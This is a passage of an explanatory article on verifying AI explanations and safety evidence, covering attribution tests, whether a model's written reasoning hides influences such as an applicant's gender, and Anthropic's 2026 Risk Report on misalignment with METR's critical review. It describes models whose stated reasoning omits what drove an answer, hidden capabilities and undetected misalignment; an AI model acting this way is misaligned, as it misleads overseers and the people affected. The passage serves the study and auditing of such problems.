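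These were restricted tasks with a few possible answers. Removing a sentence also tests only which parts of the text a model relies on, not how the model processes them. The method needs the probabilities a model gives to its answers, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family, whose suppliers don't release them. A reviewer could instead ask a closed model each question many times and count the answers, but this would take far more queries.

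### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers can read it as an explanation. This reasoning is much easier to read than a circuit, but it is also model output and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

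Barez and colleagues suggest testing a model's written reasoning by altering its inputs or intervening on its activations. Suppose a model recommends one job applicant over another and gives experience as the reason. A reviewer can swap the applicants' genders and leave everything else unchanged. If the recommendation changes but the stated reason is still experience, the written reasoning omitted the influence of gender. If the recommendation stays the same, the reviewer has ruled out only gender as a hidden influence, and only in the cases tested.

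### Evidence in developers' risk reports

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards, and some also publish broader risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment is low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards are likely to limit any harm.

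The third claim is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. The company bases this on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, on the training of the current models, and on an assessment of those models' alignment. Because the claim is that something is absent, the proxy fidelity problem applies to any support for it from a replacement model. A search that found no such misalignment would be weak evidence unless its miss rate were known. As in the hospital example, a higher miss rate is acceptable when the other evidence is already strong.

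METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one, which drug regulators would call a lack of assay sensitivity.

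Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were in a similar position to an auditor who has the tree and the lender's 95% figure but can't query the model. Anthropic could also have blocked or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions.

A developer that relies on a replacement model could make outside review easier by publishing how closely that model matches the original on the prompts used in the investigation, how much of the computation its features cover, and which findings researchers confirmed on the original model. If the developer claims that a fault is absent, it should also publish how often the same method found planted faults and how often it raised false alarms. This information will matter more as models improve, because limited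 capabilities will no longer be a good reason to think the risk is low.
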